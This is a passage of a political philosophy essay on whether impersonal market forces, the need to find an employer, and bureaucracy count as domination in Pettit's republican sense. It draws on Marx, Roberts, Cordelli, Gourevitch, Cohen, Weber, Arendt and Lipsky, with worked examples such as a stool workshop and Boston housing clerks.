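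Pettit has an answer for the simplest version of this worry, in which a competitor takes away a seller's customers. He argues that the seller still has the only option she ever had, which was to offer her goods at a certain price, not to sell to people who did not want to buy. He is right, but that option may now be worthless.

### A workshop that cannot shorten its hours

Suppose a workshop makes 100 stools a week and sells them at 10 each. Each stool costs 3 in wood and 5 in wages, so the owner makes a profit of 200 a week. She would like everyone to work a fifth fewer hours for the same weekly pay. The workshop would then make only 80 stools a week, but she would still make a profit of 60.

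Before she can do this, a rival buys a machine that makes stools more cheaply, others copy him, and the price falls to 6. The owner can buy the same machine on credit for 90 a week. With it, her workers can make 200 stools in the same hours as before.

| | Full hours | A fifth fewer hours, same pay |
|---|---|---|
| Price 10, hand tools | gains 200 a week | gains 60 a week |
| Price 6, hand tools | loses 200 a week | loses 260 a week |
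| Price 6, with the machine | gains 10 a week | loses 110 a week |

The workshop can now stay open only if it buys the machine and keeps everyone at work for the full week. The workers make twice as many stools an hour as before, but the owner can no longer afford to let them go home early. Even if they took a fifth less pay for the shorter hours, the workshop would lose 10 a week, because the payments on the machine stay the same however long it runs.

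Marx recorded a case of this kind in *Capital*. In 1863, twenty-six pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, asked for a law limiting children's working hours. The manufacturers said they deplored the existing hours but could not end them by agreement among themselves. Any firm that cut its hours alone would have lost business to the others.

The political theorist William Clare Roberts reads *Capital* as a theory of domination by market forces. Bruno Leipold's *Citizen Marx*, quoted in Spectre's *Marx's Republican Communism*, similarly holds that Marx extended the republican concern with an individual's arbitrary power to property ownership and impersonal market forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Roberts's reading, these forces resemble a master in two ways. First, just as a slave's judgement about what to do counts for little because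 he depends on his master's will, the judgement of a workshop owner who makes stools counts for little in deciding how best to use her time, because competitors who produce what pays will drive her out of business if she doesn't. Second, she has nobody to appeal to. She can fight back by making better or cheaper stools, but that only adds to the pressure on everyone else.

The rival with the machine is no freer than she is. If he had left it idle to spare her, another firm would have bought one. In the Truthout interview *Dismantling Domination*, Roberts says capitalists "must act as they do or be replaced" by more effective ones. He thinks Marx's innovation was to see that capitalists depend on the market as workers do. Earlier radicals saw the capitalist as a monopolist, much like the owner of the spring, with the government as his enforcer. In the system Marx describes, each person's livelihood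 depends on decisions by many others that nobody can predict or control.

### Whether everyone can be dominated at once

The workshop owner has lost something she valued because of other people's decisions, but Cordelli (2025), in *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?*, denies that this amounts to domination. If domination requires a will, markets cannot dominate, because they have none. If any uncontrolled power counts as domination, a hurricane dominates the people in its path. Counting only social power that gives some people a higher status than others, as Gädeke does, would exclude hurricanes. But it would also exclude markets, because everybody in a market is subject to the same price mechanism, and the mechanism itself has no status.

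The last step needs a little more support. Two households may face the same price for water when only one of them can afford it. However, that inequality comes from how much each household owns, so an objection to it is not an objection to the price mechanism itself.

*Slavery with extra steps* tries to extend Pettit's account to markets using his notion of discursive control. This is roughly the standing people have when others influence them only by giving them reasons, and they can give reasons in return. A slave lacks it because his master can ignore anything he says. The workshop owner cannot reason with a price either, but the same is true of the weather. Her inability to argue is a grievance only if somebody ought to have listened, and in a competitive market it is hard to say who that would be.

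Roberts's view also implies something that many on the left reject. Cordelli points out that a New York rentier, someone who lives on income from property, depends on the cooperation of countless other people and cannot force investors to look after her interests. If that kind of dependence is domination, she is dominated too. Cordelli thinks most republican critics of capitalism would not accept this conclusion, but notes that Roberts does. His position is coherent, though it makes domination a much less serious charge than it was when the victim was a slave.

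The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Nicholas Vrousalis among Roberts's critics. As Cordelli (2026) summarises his view, people who own the means of production always dominate simply because they own them, like slave masters, whether or not they intend to exploit anybody. On this view, it is misleading to describe the workshop owner and her workers as fellow victims of the price of stools. She cannot shorten the week, but she can decide whom to dismiss and who works on Saturday.

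Vrousalis is right that an employer's subjection to the market does not cancel her power over her workers. A plantation overseer could himself be a slave and still have power over the slaves in his charge. But the example also shows that Roberts need not choose between personal and impersonal domination. He says in the Truthout interview that impersonal domination "mediates and transforms" the other kinds.

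Cordelli has a different objection to Vrousalis. A slave master's legal title is enough to give him power over his slaves, whereas title to a workshop gives its owner power over workers only if investors and markets value what the workshop can do. After the price of stools fell to 6, nobody could have made a living by employing people to use the old hand tools. This shows that employers can lose their power through no choice of their own, but not that they lack it until then. The owner of the spring in Hayek's oasis has power over the settlers even though he doesn't control how much they need water and would lose that power if it rained.

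Louette (2023), another critic named in the encyclopedia, defends a reading of commodity fetishism in *The market ideology conception of fetishism* that connects it with ideology. Commodity fetishism is Marx's term for the way relations between people who make things come to look like relations between the things, and ideology is, roughly, the false or distorted beliefs that help to keep a society as it is. Correcting such beliefs would not free the workshop owner from market forces, because she might understand perfectly where prices come from and still go bankrupt if she shortened the week. Her case supports the argument of Mau (2021), in *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, that this "mute compulsion", a phrase he takes from Marx, is a distinct form of power that neither ideology nor violence can explain. Ideology may better explain why citizens leave the rules of the market alone,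 since manufacturers who believed that working hours were beyond human control would never have petitioned for a law.

### Rules that people could change

Hayek's second premise may be true of competitive prices, but it is not true of the rules that make competition possible. On the republican view described in openDemocracy's *Taking back the economy*, people can own something only where law, or at least custom, defines what ownership involves. On the libertarian view, ownership is a natural relationship that the law merely protects. If the republican view is right, the price of stools depends on rules about property, debt and patents that people made and that courts enforce. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* criticizes Pettit for overlooking this by treating the market as a series of exchanges between two parties. This weakens Pettit's comparison of the market to the natural environment,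 because legislatures can change the market's rules.

Hayek knew that markets need laws. He argued that general rules, laid down in advance without regard to particular people, do not subject anyone to the lawmaker's will. In *The Constitution of Liberty* he likens them to laws of nature, because people can learn them and plan around them. The comparison is fair for a stable law of contract, but not for a minister's power to change the tariff on stools whenever she likes. Workshop owners would have good reason to flatter her, and if nobody could check her, she, rather than the market, would dominate them.

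A limit on working hours is a more serious problem for Hayek's fourth premise. Suppose the law cuts the working week by a fifth in every workshop and everyone keeps the same pay. A workshop with the machine now makes 160 stools at a total cost of 1,070, just under 6.70 each. If all its competitors are in the same position, the price must rise to about that level, and the owner can have the shorter week she wanted without going bankrupt. Customers pay about 0.70 more for a stool. No official decides how long any particular person works, so the law relieves competitive pressure without putting the workshop under anyone's arbitrary power.

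The Staffordshire potters got a law of this kind in 1864, when Parliament extended the Factory Acts to their industry. Hayek did not object to such laws in principle. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he says that limits on working hours are fully compatible with competition, and that the question in each case is whether the benefits are worth the cost. If so, people can change what the market produces by changing the general rules, and do not have to choose between submitting to the market and submitting to other people's orders.

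Their ability to do so has limits. If foreign workshops could keep the longer week and sell stools at 6, the law would put the domestic ones out of business. A government that wanted shorter hours would be in much the same position as the owner was. Partly for this reason, Cordelli doubts that any single state can effectively control the capitalist economy.

### Effects that people foresee and allow

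Hayek could reply that even if people make the rules, they do not intend what happens to any particular person under them. Nobody who supported the law of contract wanted this workshop to fail. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he says that people have agreed to keep and enforce rules that improve everyone's chances, even though some people will fail undeservedly.

People who keep a rule knowing that it will ruin some of those who live under it are responsible for that choice, even if they cannot tell whom it will ruin. Cordelli recounts how the US Federal Reserve engineered high interest rates in the early 1980s to bring down inflation. Investors held on to their money, and manufacturing in the Rust Belt lost two million jobs, although the factories and workers could produce as much as before. The Federal Reserve did not choose which plants would close, but it could expect that making borrowing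 expensive would close some. It may have been right to accept those closures, but it could not reasonably have told the unemployed that nobody had made a decision.

Foreseeing and allowing an effect is enough for responsibility, but not obviously for domination. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* gives the example of a house that floods because the state failed to collect the taxes needed to repair a levee. It notes that people disagree about whether this interferes with the owner's freedom in the relevant sense, and that they can do so without being mistaken about the facts. The state has wronged the owner if it neglected a duty. But if the whole valley lost its protection because of a budget that applied to everyone, the owner was not living at an official's discretion.

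It would be different if an official could decide, house by house, whose part of the levee to repair. The same distinction applies to helping people whom the market has ruined. A government that can rescue any firm it chooses gives every struggling owner a reason to court its ministers, whereas one that pays a fixed benefit to everybody who loses a job does not. Hayek accepted that the state could guarantee a minimum income outside the market. His fear of other people's power is a good argument against selective rescues, but it gives no reason to prefer an uncorrected market to fixed benefits.

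Unintended results can create a dominator. Nobody meant the second spring to dry up, and competition can likewise leave a town with a single seller. But Roberts's comparison with a master does not give enough support to the claim that an unintended result can itself dominate when it puts nobody in anyone's power. The comparison is most convincing about what the workshop owner cannot do, and least convincing about whether anyone could have let her do it, which was the point of Pettit's doorkeeper example.

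Cordelli thinks critics of the market can state their complaint better without the word "domination". She imagines a computer that makes some of the most important decisions in a person's life, such as whether to have children and what career to follow. It is reliable and transparent, and decides in ways the person could reasonably endorse. She argues that something is still wrong, because people who take no part in shaping their lives cannot regard those lives as their own. She calls this alienation, and thinks citizens suffer from it when their society's future depends on investors trying to guess what other investors expect. Her remedy is for citizens to plan investment democratically.

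This describes the potters well, since they could not get what they said they wanted until Parliament decided for all of them. But Hayek's warning applies more strongly to planning investment than to limiting hours. A limit on hours can be the same for every workshop, whereas a planning body with a fixed budget has to choose which workshops get the money. Unless strict rules governed that choice, workshop owners would again have to please whoever made it.

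## Workers who must find some employer

A worker in a stool workshop who dislikes her boss can leave and work for another workshop if others are hiring. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, notes that Pettit and Lovett treat free exchange in a competitive market as a model case of non-domination, because nobody can impose their will on a person who can easily go elsewhere.

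Nineteenth-century American radicals, whom historians call labour republicans, held that a worker may be free to leave any one employer and still be unfree, because she must have one. She can avoid working for any particular employer in town by signing on with another, but if she owns nothing she could use to make a living, she can't avoid them all, and whichever she chooses will tell her what to do.

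### The Knights of Labor

In *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth*, Gourevitch (2015) finds the fullest version of this argument in the Knights of Labor, the largest workers' organisation in nineteenth-century America. Philadelphia garment workers founded it in 1869. In 1887 it was organising sugar workers around Thibodaux, Louisiana, most of them black and many of them employed by their former owners. Planters paid about 50 cents a day in pasteboard tickets, which workers could spend only at overpriced plantation stores. When thousands went on strike, the state militia forced many of them into the town, and white vigilantes then spent three days killing unarmed strikers and their families. Days earlier, the Knights' journal had printed a letter from a local member who hoped they would soon lease a plantation and run it as a cooperative.

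The violence at Thibodaux shows what planters and officials would do to keep control of labour, but it was carried out by particular people, not an impersonal force. The Knights also made the more ambitious claim that wage labour was a kind of servitude even where nobody used violence, in the shoe factories of Massachusetts as much as in the cane fields. They demanded "a republicanization of labour, as well as a republicanization of government", as quoted on a University of Oxford politics blog.

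Gourevitch follows their argument through the stages of getting a job. Before a worker signs anything, her lack of property compels her to look for an employer, which he calls structural domination. Her need then lets the employer dictate the terms, and the more desperate she is, the worse they will be. Once she starts work, she has to obey orders on everything the contract leaves out. George McNeill, a leading Knight, said that "he who sells his labor sells himself". A worker can't hand over a day's labour and go home, as she could if she were selling a hat, so she has to stay and do as the buyer says.

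The Knights supported laws against child labour, long hours and payment in tickets, but thought such laws could only narrow an employer's discretion. They believed workers would have to own and manage their workplaces together to abolish it, so they founded about 500 producer cooperatives.

Their remarks about orders at work fit Pettit's definition easily, since a boss is a person with a will. The compulsion to look for a boss is harder to classify. Gourevitch (2013), in *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work*, describes it as having no reasonable alternative to selling one's labour. In a passage that Bryan quotes, he writes that people without property cannot steal or count on charity, and that "even if some can become owners not all can".

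### Ten people and one key

In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagines ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Anyone could pick it up and open the door, but the door lets only one person through and then locks for good. Nobody tries. Each person is free to leave, since none of the others would interfere, but only on condition that the others stay. Cohen says the group suffers from collective unfreedom, because its members cannot all leave even though any one of them could.

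He thought British workers were in a similar position. Some immigrants had arrived with very little and ended up owning shops, so a worker could escape wage labour. But there was room for only so many shops, and capitalism requires most people to remain employees. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from a shopkeeper's success that the people still in the factory must have chosen to be there.

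Collective unfreedom is not always a grievance, however. Cohen also describes a hotel with a hundred guests and a coach trip with forty seats. The hundred guests are collectively unfree to take the trip, but if only thirty want to go, this doesn't matter to anybody.

Collective unfreedom does not establish domination either. In Cohen's example, a jailer designed the room's door to let out only one of the ten people inside. If a rockfall had trapped them instead, leaving a gap just stable enough for one person to crawl through, they would be equally unfree collectively but would not be subject to anyone's will.

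The room also has no employers. Suppose food reaches the ten prisoners through five hatches, and the keeper of each hatch gives meals to those who obey him. A prisoner can go to a different hatch every morning, but she has to eat at one of them. This is much closer to the Knights' complaint. The keeper whose hatch she is using might dominate her, or all five keepers together might, or whoever keeps the door locked.

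### The owners as a class

Gourevitch argues that workers have "many masters". *Up Close and Personal* explains that he starts from Roman slavery, which depended on citizens to defend the law and catch runaways. In his view, all these citizens dominated every slave, and owners of productive property likewise dominate every worker. The owners don't need to have a particular worker in mind, as long as they intend to defend the unequal ownership that leaves workers dependent.

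The paper questions why he counts only owners as dominators. Employees of free-market think tanks and workers who believe in upholding property law defend the same system. If defending it were enough to make someone a dominator, many workers would dominate themselves. The paper concludes that such people help to cause domination without being dominators, much as Gädeke says of her peripheral agents. This seems right, because a shareholder in a distant brewery cannot tell a stool-maker what to do.

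In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis also holds that capitalists dominate workers as a class, but he distinguishes capitalists from "regulators", the agents, roles and norms that keep the domination in place. In one of his examples, a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. If anyone might have fallen in, he dominates her only as one person dominates another. If a third party has been pushing women, and only women, into pits, the domination is structural. The man is still the dominator, and the third party is the regulator. Under capitalism, the chief regulator is the state, which enforces property and contracts. Vrousalis thinks people who say structures dominate confuse what makes domination possible with who dominates.

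Capitalists as a whole are not a group agent, so Vrousalis has to explain how they can hold power together. He imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards. Some of the guards are former prisoners who got out through the few loopholes. Each guard benefits from the prison and can maintain order in his own part of it. The guards remain about one per cent of the population throughout the prison's existence, although nobody planned that. He argues that the guards have collective power over the prisoners without any shared intention to keep them in.

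The example shows that people can subordinate others without a plan. But each guard already has power over the prisoners in front of him, so the prison contains ten dominators whether or not the guards also dominate as a group. An unemployed worker is in a different position, because no owner can yet give her orders. If employers agree to blacklist anyone who has joined a union, they are at least what Lovett calls a latent team, and a worker on the list is at their joint mercy. Without such an understanding, she still needs some owner's permission to work, but the owners don't form a group that could grant or refuse it.

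Vrousalis contrasts two bosses who tell a cook to make an omelette with mushrooms instead of tomatoes. Under capitalism, the cook understands that using tomatoes might get her fired. Where taxes equalize incomes after production, she understands only that tomatoes are scarce. Vrousalis concludes that a society could have markets and prices without this kind of domination. But the second boss may still have other powers, such as sending a cook she dislikes to the worst shift, and equal pay would not protect the cook from that.

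### Particular employers and the people who give them power

Cicerchia (2022), in *Structural domination in the labor market*, agrees with critics of neo-republicanism that its idea of domination is too narrow, but warns that an account without agents might fail to explain how structures persist. She argues that the way firms organise work gives people incentives to build structures deliberately, and that these structures then dominate workers in ways nobody intended. Suppose every workshop owner in a town divides stool-making into tasks that a newcomer can learn in a morning, in order to save on training. Any worker in town is then easy to replace, so she gains nothing by threatening to quit.

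This explains why employers have so much power better than a theory of class conspiracy does. It is less helpful in identifying who dominates whom. An owner who simplifies the jobs in her own firm adds a little to the power of every other employer in town, but only her own employees have to do what she says.

*Up Close and Personal* therefore counts only a worker's own employer, and any manager with discretion over her, as her dominators. It defends this view against Michael Thompson, who argues that the market leaves employers too little choice to be dominators. The paper's reply fits the owner who could not shorten the week but still decided whom to dismiss. The paper adds that most owners could accept a lower profit without becoming destitute. That may not be true of the owner of a workshop on the edge of bankruptcy, who might have to look for an employer herself.

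The job applicant is the difficult case for this view. She has no boss yet, so nobody dominates her, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she is not free to refuse a relationship in which somebody will. *Up Close and Personal* discusses a similar case. When Amazon announced plans for a second headquarters in 2017, 238 American cities bid for it, by Bryan's count, and some offered to rename streets or build the company an airport lounge. The paper grants that most of these cities had no relationship with Amazon that could count as domination, but argues that they were inviting one, and that anyone who objects to domination has reason to change the conditions that make cities invite it.

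The applicant has a stronger complaint than the woman in Gädeke's sexist society who lives without men. That woman has stayed out of any man's power, but the applicant must be in some employer's power by the end of the month or go hungry. She already has reason to hide her union card and laugh at an interviewer's jokes. Pettit could say that she is only at risk of domination, but when the risk is close to certain, the distinction is little comfort to her. It still describes accurately who can do what to her, since no employer can do more than turn her away until she is hired.

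### What makes an alternative reasonable

All of this assumes that the applicant has no reasonable alternative to employment. Tom O'Shea, who sympathises with Gourevitch's conclusion, complains that Gourevitch gives no test of what is reasonable. Bryan looks for one in Cohen, who counts an alternative as unacceptable if it is both particularly bad and worse than what the person is doing. Cohen measures an option by its expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probability. Serena Olsaretti suggests instead that an option is unacceptable if it means sacrificing a basic need.

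Suppose a worker's job is worth 60 on some scale of well-being, and anyone below 40 cannot afford enough food. She could quit and open a stall, which has a 30 per cent chance of bringing her to 200 and a 70 per cent chance of leaving her at 10. The stall's expected utility is 67, so by Cohen's measure it is no worse than the job, and she is not forced to stay. By Olsaretti's measure, the stall is hardly an acceptable alternative, because it will probably leave her hungry. Bryan expects the two tests to agree in most cases, but where they differ, Olsaretti's seems better for poor people, who can't repeat the gamble until their luck averages out.

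A basic income, an unconditional payment from the state to every citizen, could make the stall acceptable on either test. If it kept her at 45 even when the stall failed, she could try it without risking hunger. Other proposals would give citizens capital to start businesses, or have the state offer a job to anyone who wants one. Bryan accepts that such policies can provide reasonable alternatives to working for a capitalist, but he denies that this is enough to end structural domination.

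Bryan argues that people who work for themselves may still depend on others. A developer who sells phone apps has no boss, but Apple and Google decide whether their stores will carry her work and what share of the revenue they take. Cohen had described a garment worker who must own a sewing machine to get a job, but can earn a living with it only on a capitalist's terms. Bryan therefore adds an "independent production criterion", which concerns how far workers need the cooperation or permission of others to meet their basic needs through work, and whether anything forces those others to take the workers' interests into account. Relying on others is harmless in itself, but it becomes dependence, and so domination, when those others can decide as they please.

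This criterion fits the app developer's position well, but it may be too broad. A baker relies on customers who need not consider her interests. If she is not dominated because she has many customers and no single one matters, then a worker with many possible employers should not be dominated either. Bryan can answer that wealth is far more concentrated among investors and platforms than among people who buy bread. That is a reason to worry about concentrated power, as Pettit does, but less clearly a reason to think that every worker in a competitive market is dominated. Bryan also says that domination can hold between people who do not know of each other, which gives up the awareness condition that Pettit uses to avoid finding domination everywhere.

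### Basic income, exit and control

Some of Bryan's practical conclusions do not depend on the criterion. Some basic income trials have paid around $6,000 a year, which he says might buy an American household's groceries but not its housing or heating. People who receive that much still need a job. The money makes quitting easier, and some neo-republicans think that an easy exit is protection enough, because a boss who goes too far will lose his staff. But Gourevitch calls the threat to leave "a kind of nuclear option". Supervisors know that a worker is unlikely to resign over a pointless task or an unfair shift.

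A state job guarantee adds another employer, which may treat workers better than the others do. This could greatly improve workers' bargaining position, which is one reason Bryan prefers it to a small basic income. But workers would still need an employer, so the guarantee doesn't satisfy anyone who, like the Knights, objects to that need itself.

A basic income high enough to live on would let any one worker leave, but not all of them at once, since somebody has to produce the food and the tax revenue. Cohen's collective unfreedom would therefore remain even with a generous basic income, as it would under almost any arrangement, because people need food. The Knights' cooperatives addressed a different problem, the need to work for a boss. If workers jointly owned and ran every workshop, everyone would still have to work, but nobody would need a boss to do so. They might have to obey a majority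 of their colleagues, but they would partly control that power.

Cooperatives would still need loans, premises and customers. Bryan argues that regulation alone will not give people enough control over those who provide these. Rules can stop a platform from discriminating, for instance, while leaving it free to raise its fees. He wants to redistribute such powers or put them under democratic control. The closer this comes to having officials choose which workshops get money, the more Hayek's objection to planning applies.

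None of these proposals depends on there being a single master behind the labour market. Legislators and voters keep the property laws that leave some people with nothing to live on but wages, and employers use the resulting power. Knowing who dominates is also a poor guide to who deserves blame. *Up Close and Personal* compares two men under nineteenth-century British marriage law, a husband who campaigns against his legal power over his wife and a bachelor who defends the law. Only the husband dominates a wife, but the bachelor is the one to blame for helping to keep the law in place.

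## Bureaucracy as rule by nobody

The political thinker Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy rule by nobody, and thought it could be among the most tyrannical kinds of government. Someone whose benefits have stopped may phone an office for weeks and speak to a dozen people, none of whom made the decision, whereas a worker who resents her boss's power at least knows whose power it is. The German sociologist Max Weber, whose account of bureaucracy most later writers start from, believed that bureaucracies do have masters, but doubted that the masters could always control them.

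### Weber on command

Weber's word for rule was *Herrschaft*, which translators render as "domination", "authority" or "imperative control". In *Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) defines it as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. He defines power more broadly, as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, on whatever basis. A mugger has power over his victim, while a tax office has *Herrschaft* because most people who receive its demands pay them.

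Weber's definition is neutral. A tax office that courts and parliament strictly control may not dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, but it has *Herrschaft* as long as people obey it. Both definitions require somebody at the top, since a command has to come from someone.

Weber also considered a wider sense of the word. A bank with a monopoly of credit can dictate terms to borrowers, who have no duty to obey it but need the money. Weber called this domination through a constellation of interests, and contrasted it with domination through authority, where people are supposed to obey a prince or a magistrate whether or not it suits them. Hayek's owner of the only spring has the first kind of power. Weber reserved *Herrschaft* for the second, because the wider sense was so broad that it would apply even in drawing rooms and lecture halls. But he observed that a borrower may feel more oppressed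 than a subject, because no rules limit what the bank can demand.

### Why officials are hard to resist or replace

According to Weber, modern rulers exercise their day-to-day authority through bureaucracy. Each office has a fixed competence, meaning the matters it may decide and the means it may use. Its officials are trained for the work and keep written files. They apply general rules to each case regardless of who the person is, and they owe their duty to the office rather than to a particular lord.

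These features make officials hard to resist. A citizen who quarrels with one official will meet another who reads the same file and applies the same rule. An official who objects can do little, because he handles one step of a larger task and depends on his salary. Rulers cannot easily do without the officials either, since nobody else knows how to collect taxes. Weber pointed out that an invading army usually keeps a conquered country's officials in their jobs, and that Bismarck's officials went on working much as before after he lost office.

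Weber thought that although a bureaucracy will work for any master, expertise and secrecy also give its officials power over their masters, who are amateurs by comparison. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, Weber says, the officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. This was hardly rule by nobody, since the officials had overruled the king.

The phrase "iron cage", which readers often use to sum up Weber's view of bureaucracy, comes from a passage about the economy in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, as translated in 1930 by the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Near the end of the book, Weber writes that the Puritans wanted to work in a calling, whereas we are forced to. One Puritan preacher had taught that care for possessions should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak. Weber writes that in the modern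 economic order, which shapes the life of everyone born into it, the cloak has become a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a casing as hard as steel. Parsons translated this as "iron cage" and later gave inconsistent explanations of where he had found the phrase. In one of them, he said he had looked up John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, in which a despairing man sits in such a cage.

Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, thinks Parsons's translation, "iron cage", misses a disturbing part of Weber's idea. Steel is made by people, whereas iron is an element. A shell also suggests that the creature inside has grown to fit it, while a cage leaves the prisoner's powers intact. If Baehr is right, the shell describes the daughter who has learned to take small steps better than it describes the greengrocer who resents his slogan.

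In a 1918 essay on Germany's parliament, Weber expressed the fear that bureaucracy and machines were together building a shell of future bondage. He wanted a parliament strong enough to question officials and inspect their work, a remedy that assumes there are people to question.

### Arendt's three claims

Arendt (1958), in *The Human Condition*, traces rule by nobody to the household. In her account, a man in ancient Greece ruled his household alone and met other citizens as equals outside it. She compares modern society to one enormous household whose members are all supposed to have the same interest and opinion. So many people share this interest and opinion that the household no longer needs a head to enforce them, but the nobody in charge "does not cease to rule for having lost its personality". Society expects its members to behave, which means following its many rules, and leaves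 little room for what she calls action, the capacity to start something new. Her examples of rule by nobody include the opinion of polite society and the economists' invisible hand, but she considers bureaucracy the most social form of government and the last stage of government in the nation-state.

Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, argues more directly that such rule is tyrannical. The Greeks classified governments by whether one man, a few, the best or the many ruled. Arendt adds bureaucracy, an intricate system of bureaus in which no one can be held responsible. She argues that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, rule by nobody is the most tyrannical of all, because "there is no one left who could even be asked to answer". In an essay version for The New York Review of Books, she writes that a fully developed bureaucracy leaves people nobody to argue with,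 bring grievances to or put pressure on. She thought this helped explain the chaotic unrest of the 1960s. First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody* adds that protesters who could find nobody responsible attacked "the System" instead.

These passages contain three claims: that nobody decides, that nobody is responsible, and that people have nobody to address. Each can be true without the others.

Suppose a city pays pensioners a heating allowance, and one woman's payments stop in January. One clerk had stamped her renewal form with the date it arrived, a second had closed every file stamped after 30 November, and a third had posted the letters. A committee that disbanded years ago chose the deadline, and none of the clerks can waive it. In a sense, nobody decided that this woman should lose her allowance. The head of the department may still be responsible if she knew that forms were going out late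 and did nothing. If a tribunal hears appeals, the woman also has somebody to make her case to. Suppose instead that a secret panel considers each pensioner's case and sends out unsigned letters. The panel's members do decide, and are responsible for their decisions, but the woman has nobody to make her case to.

Arendt did not think that working in a bureaucracy excused anyone. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her book on the trial of the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews, she rejected the plea that he was a mere functionary whose work anyone else could have done. Her later remark about responsibility therefore means that citizens cannot find out whom to blame for what a bureaucracy does, or make that person answer for it, not that nobody deserves blame.

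### Officials who can lose a file

Many officials decide far more than Arendt's description suggests. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studies those who deal with the public face to face, such as teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. He argues that their decisions and routines effectively become the policies they are supposed to carry out. Police officers choose whom to arrest. Prison guards can file a damaging report on an inmate for "silent insolence", which may mean no more than a look. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce this discretion. In most American welfare departments, the regulations were so long and changed so often that workers could consistently follow only the most basic ones.

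Lipsky's best example is a rule meant to leave officials nothing to decide. In 1968, under federal pressure, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a plan to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff were to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused them all would go to the bottom of the waiting list. The plan did not work. Many staff disliked the rule and wanted to keep favouring their traditional clients, elderly white people on low incomes. They told these applicants how to have their cases treated as emergencies. Other applicants' files went missing. Managers of individual projects failed to report vacancies, or showed unwanted applicants only the unattractive or unsafe flats.

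The clerk could find an applicant's file or leave it lost, though an applicant who asked about her place on the list might have thought a formula would decide it. The clerk's power fits Pettit's definition of domination well. The rules had given the applicant an option, a place in the queue, and the clerk could take it away with little risk of punishment, whether or not the applicant knew it.

Lipsky also found that officials often deny that they have discretion. Saying "It's the law" protects them from clients' demands and from having to admit to themselves how far their work falls short of what they had hoped to do. An official who says that nobody decided may therefore be the person who made the decision.

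Clients' behavior is further evidence that they face people with power over them. Most cannot go elsewhere, and an agency that already has more applicants than it can serve loses nothing by displeasing one of them. Lipsky describes clients who ingratiate themselves with the staff and wonder whether to insist on their rights at the risk of making an enemy. In one of his examples, a woman on welfare lives in public housing and needs a legal services lawyer to get her son back into school after he was suspended over his encounters with the police. She has to deal with five sets of officials and has reason to be careful with all of them. In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka (2017) names three ways in which front-line officials can go wrong, by becoming indifferent, an enforcer or a caregiver, and a claimant has reason to work out quickly which of these she is dealing with.

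On this rival analysis, a bureaucracy contains many small dominators. Their power has limits. Staff need clients to cooperate, and clients who refuse can make work for them by appealing. Legislators and senior administrators set the levels of benefit and the main conditions for getting it. Some jobs, such as handling gun permits, involve little discretion. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* objects that Lipsky pays too little attention to managers, who have significant discretion and can influence that of their front-line staff. If that is right, there are more dominators higher up, which does not support Arendt's view that nobody rules.

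Her claim that nobody decides is more plausible about the combined result of officials' decisions. Lipsky says that these separate decisions add up to the agency's policy, and nobody need have chosen the whole. Specialisation has a similar effect, because a worker who only checks eligibility never has to consider a family's situation as a whole. The overall policy, like a market price, can arise without anyone choosing it. But the workshop owner who wanted a shorter week could find nobody who could grant it, whereas a Boston applicant was often talking to someone who could have found her a flat.

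Sometimes an agency takes away its staff's power to help. In the late 1960s, welfare rights campaigners pressed caseworkers to use their discretion to give large numbers of recipients special grants for furniture and other items. Welfare departments across the United States responded by abolishing the grants, so caseworkers could truthfully say that they had no power to help. Recipients then depended less on their caseworkers' moods, but they could no longer get the grants, and campaigners could no longer win them by putting pressure on caseworkers. People whom few recipients could reach had made the decision to abolish the grants.

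### When there is nobody to ask

Arendt concludes that rule by nobody is the worst tyranny because she defines tyranny as government that gives no account of itself. People get no explanation from a tyrant, who could give one but refuses, or from the heating deadline, which cannot give one. But a tyrant can also do as he likes with his subjects, which on Pettit's view is what makes him a dominator. If nobody is behind the deadline, and the city as a whole does not count as an agent, Pettit would have to say that the pensioner is not dominated.

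When somebody does hold the power, the domination is worse by Pettit's own standard if people have nobody to address, because complaints and appeals are ordinary ways of controlling how officials use their power. The Boston clerks were harder to control because applicants could not tell whether a clerk or the formula had kept them waiting.

The pensioner's case is different, because nobody can use the deadline against her. But she has no hearing. Her form may have been late because the city sent it to the wrong address, and it is nobody's job to listen to her. The households in the town short of water could at least argue with their official. But arguing was worthwhile only because the official could turn the water back on for anyone she chose, and that power also meant everybody had to please her. A tribunal that must hear every claimant, give reasons and follow published rules would let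 the pensioner argue her case without having to please anyone. People can therefore have somebody to appeal to without being dominated, and the lack of a hearing is a wrong in itself, whether or not anybody dominates them.

Some people also have good reason to prefer rule by nobody. Applicants whose files the Boston staff mislaid would have been much better off with a formula that really did settle everything. Lipsky observes that the public wants officials to be impartial but also to make allowances for special circumstances, so reformers restrict discretion at one time and restore it at another. Some health planners, for example, wrote fixed procedures for untrained ambulance dispatchers, while others wanted to replace untrained admission clerks with professionals who would be more sensitive to patients' problems. Replacing officials with software is a more drastic way to restrict discretion.

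A tribunal would not satisfy Arendt. In her essay for The New York Review of Books, she complains that bureaucracy deprives everybody of political freedom, meaning the power to act. A pensioner who wins her appeal still has no part in setting the deadline, and neither do the clerks. This is a serious complaint, similar to Cordelli's about citizens whose future depends on investors' guesses. But it is about being shut out of politics, and it would apply even if the deadline were generous and nobody ever missed it.

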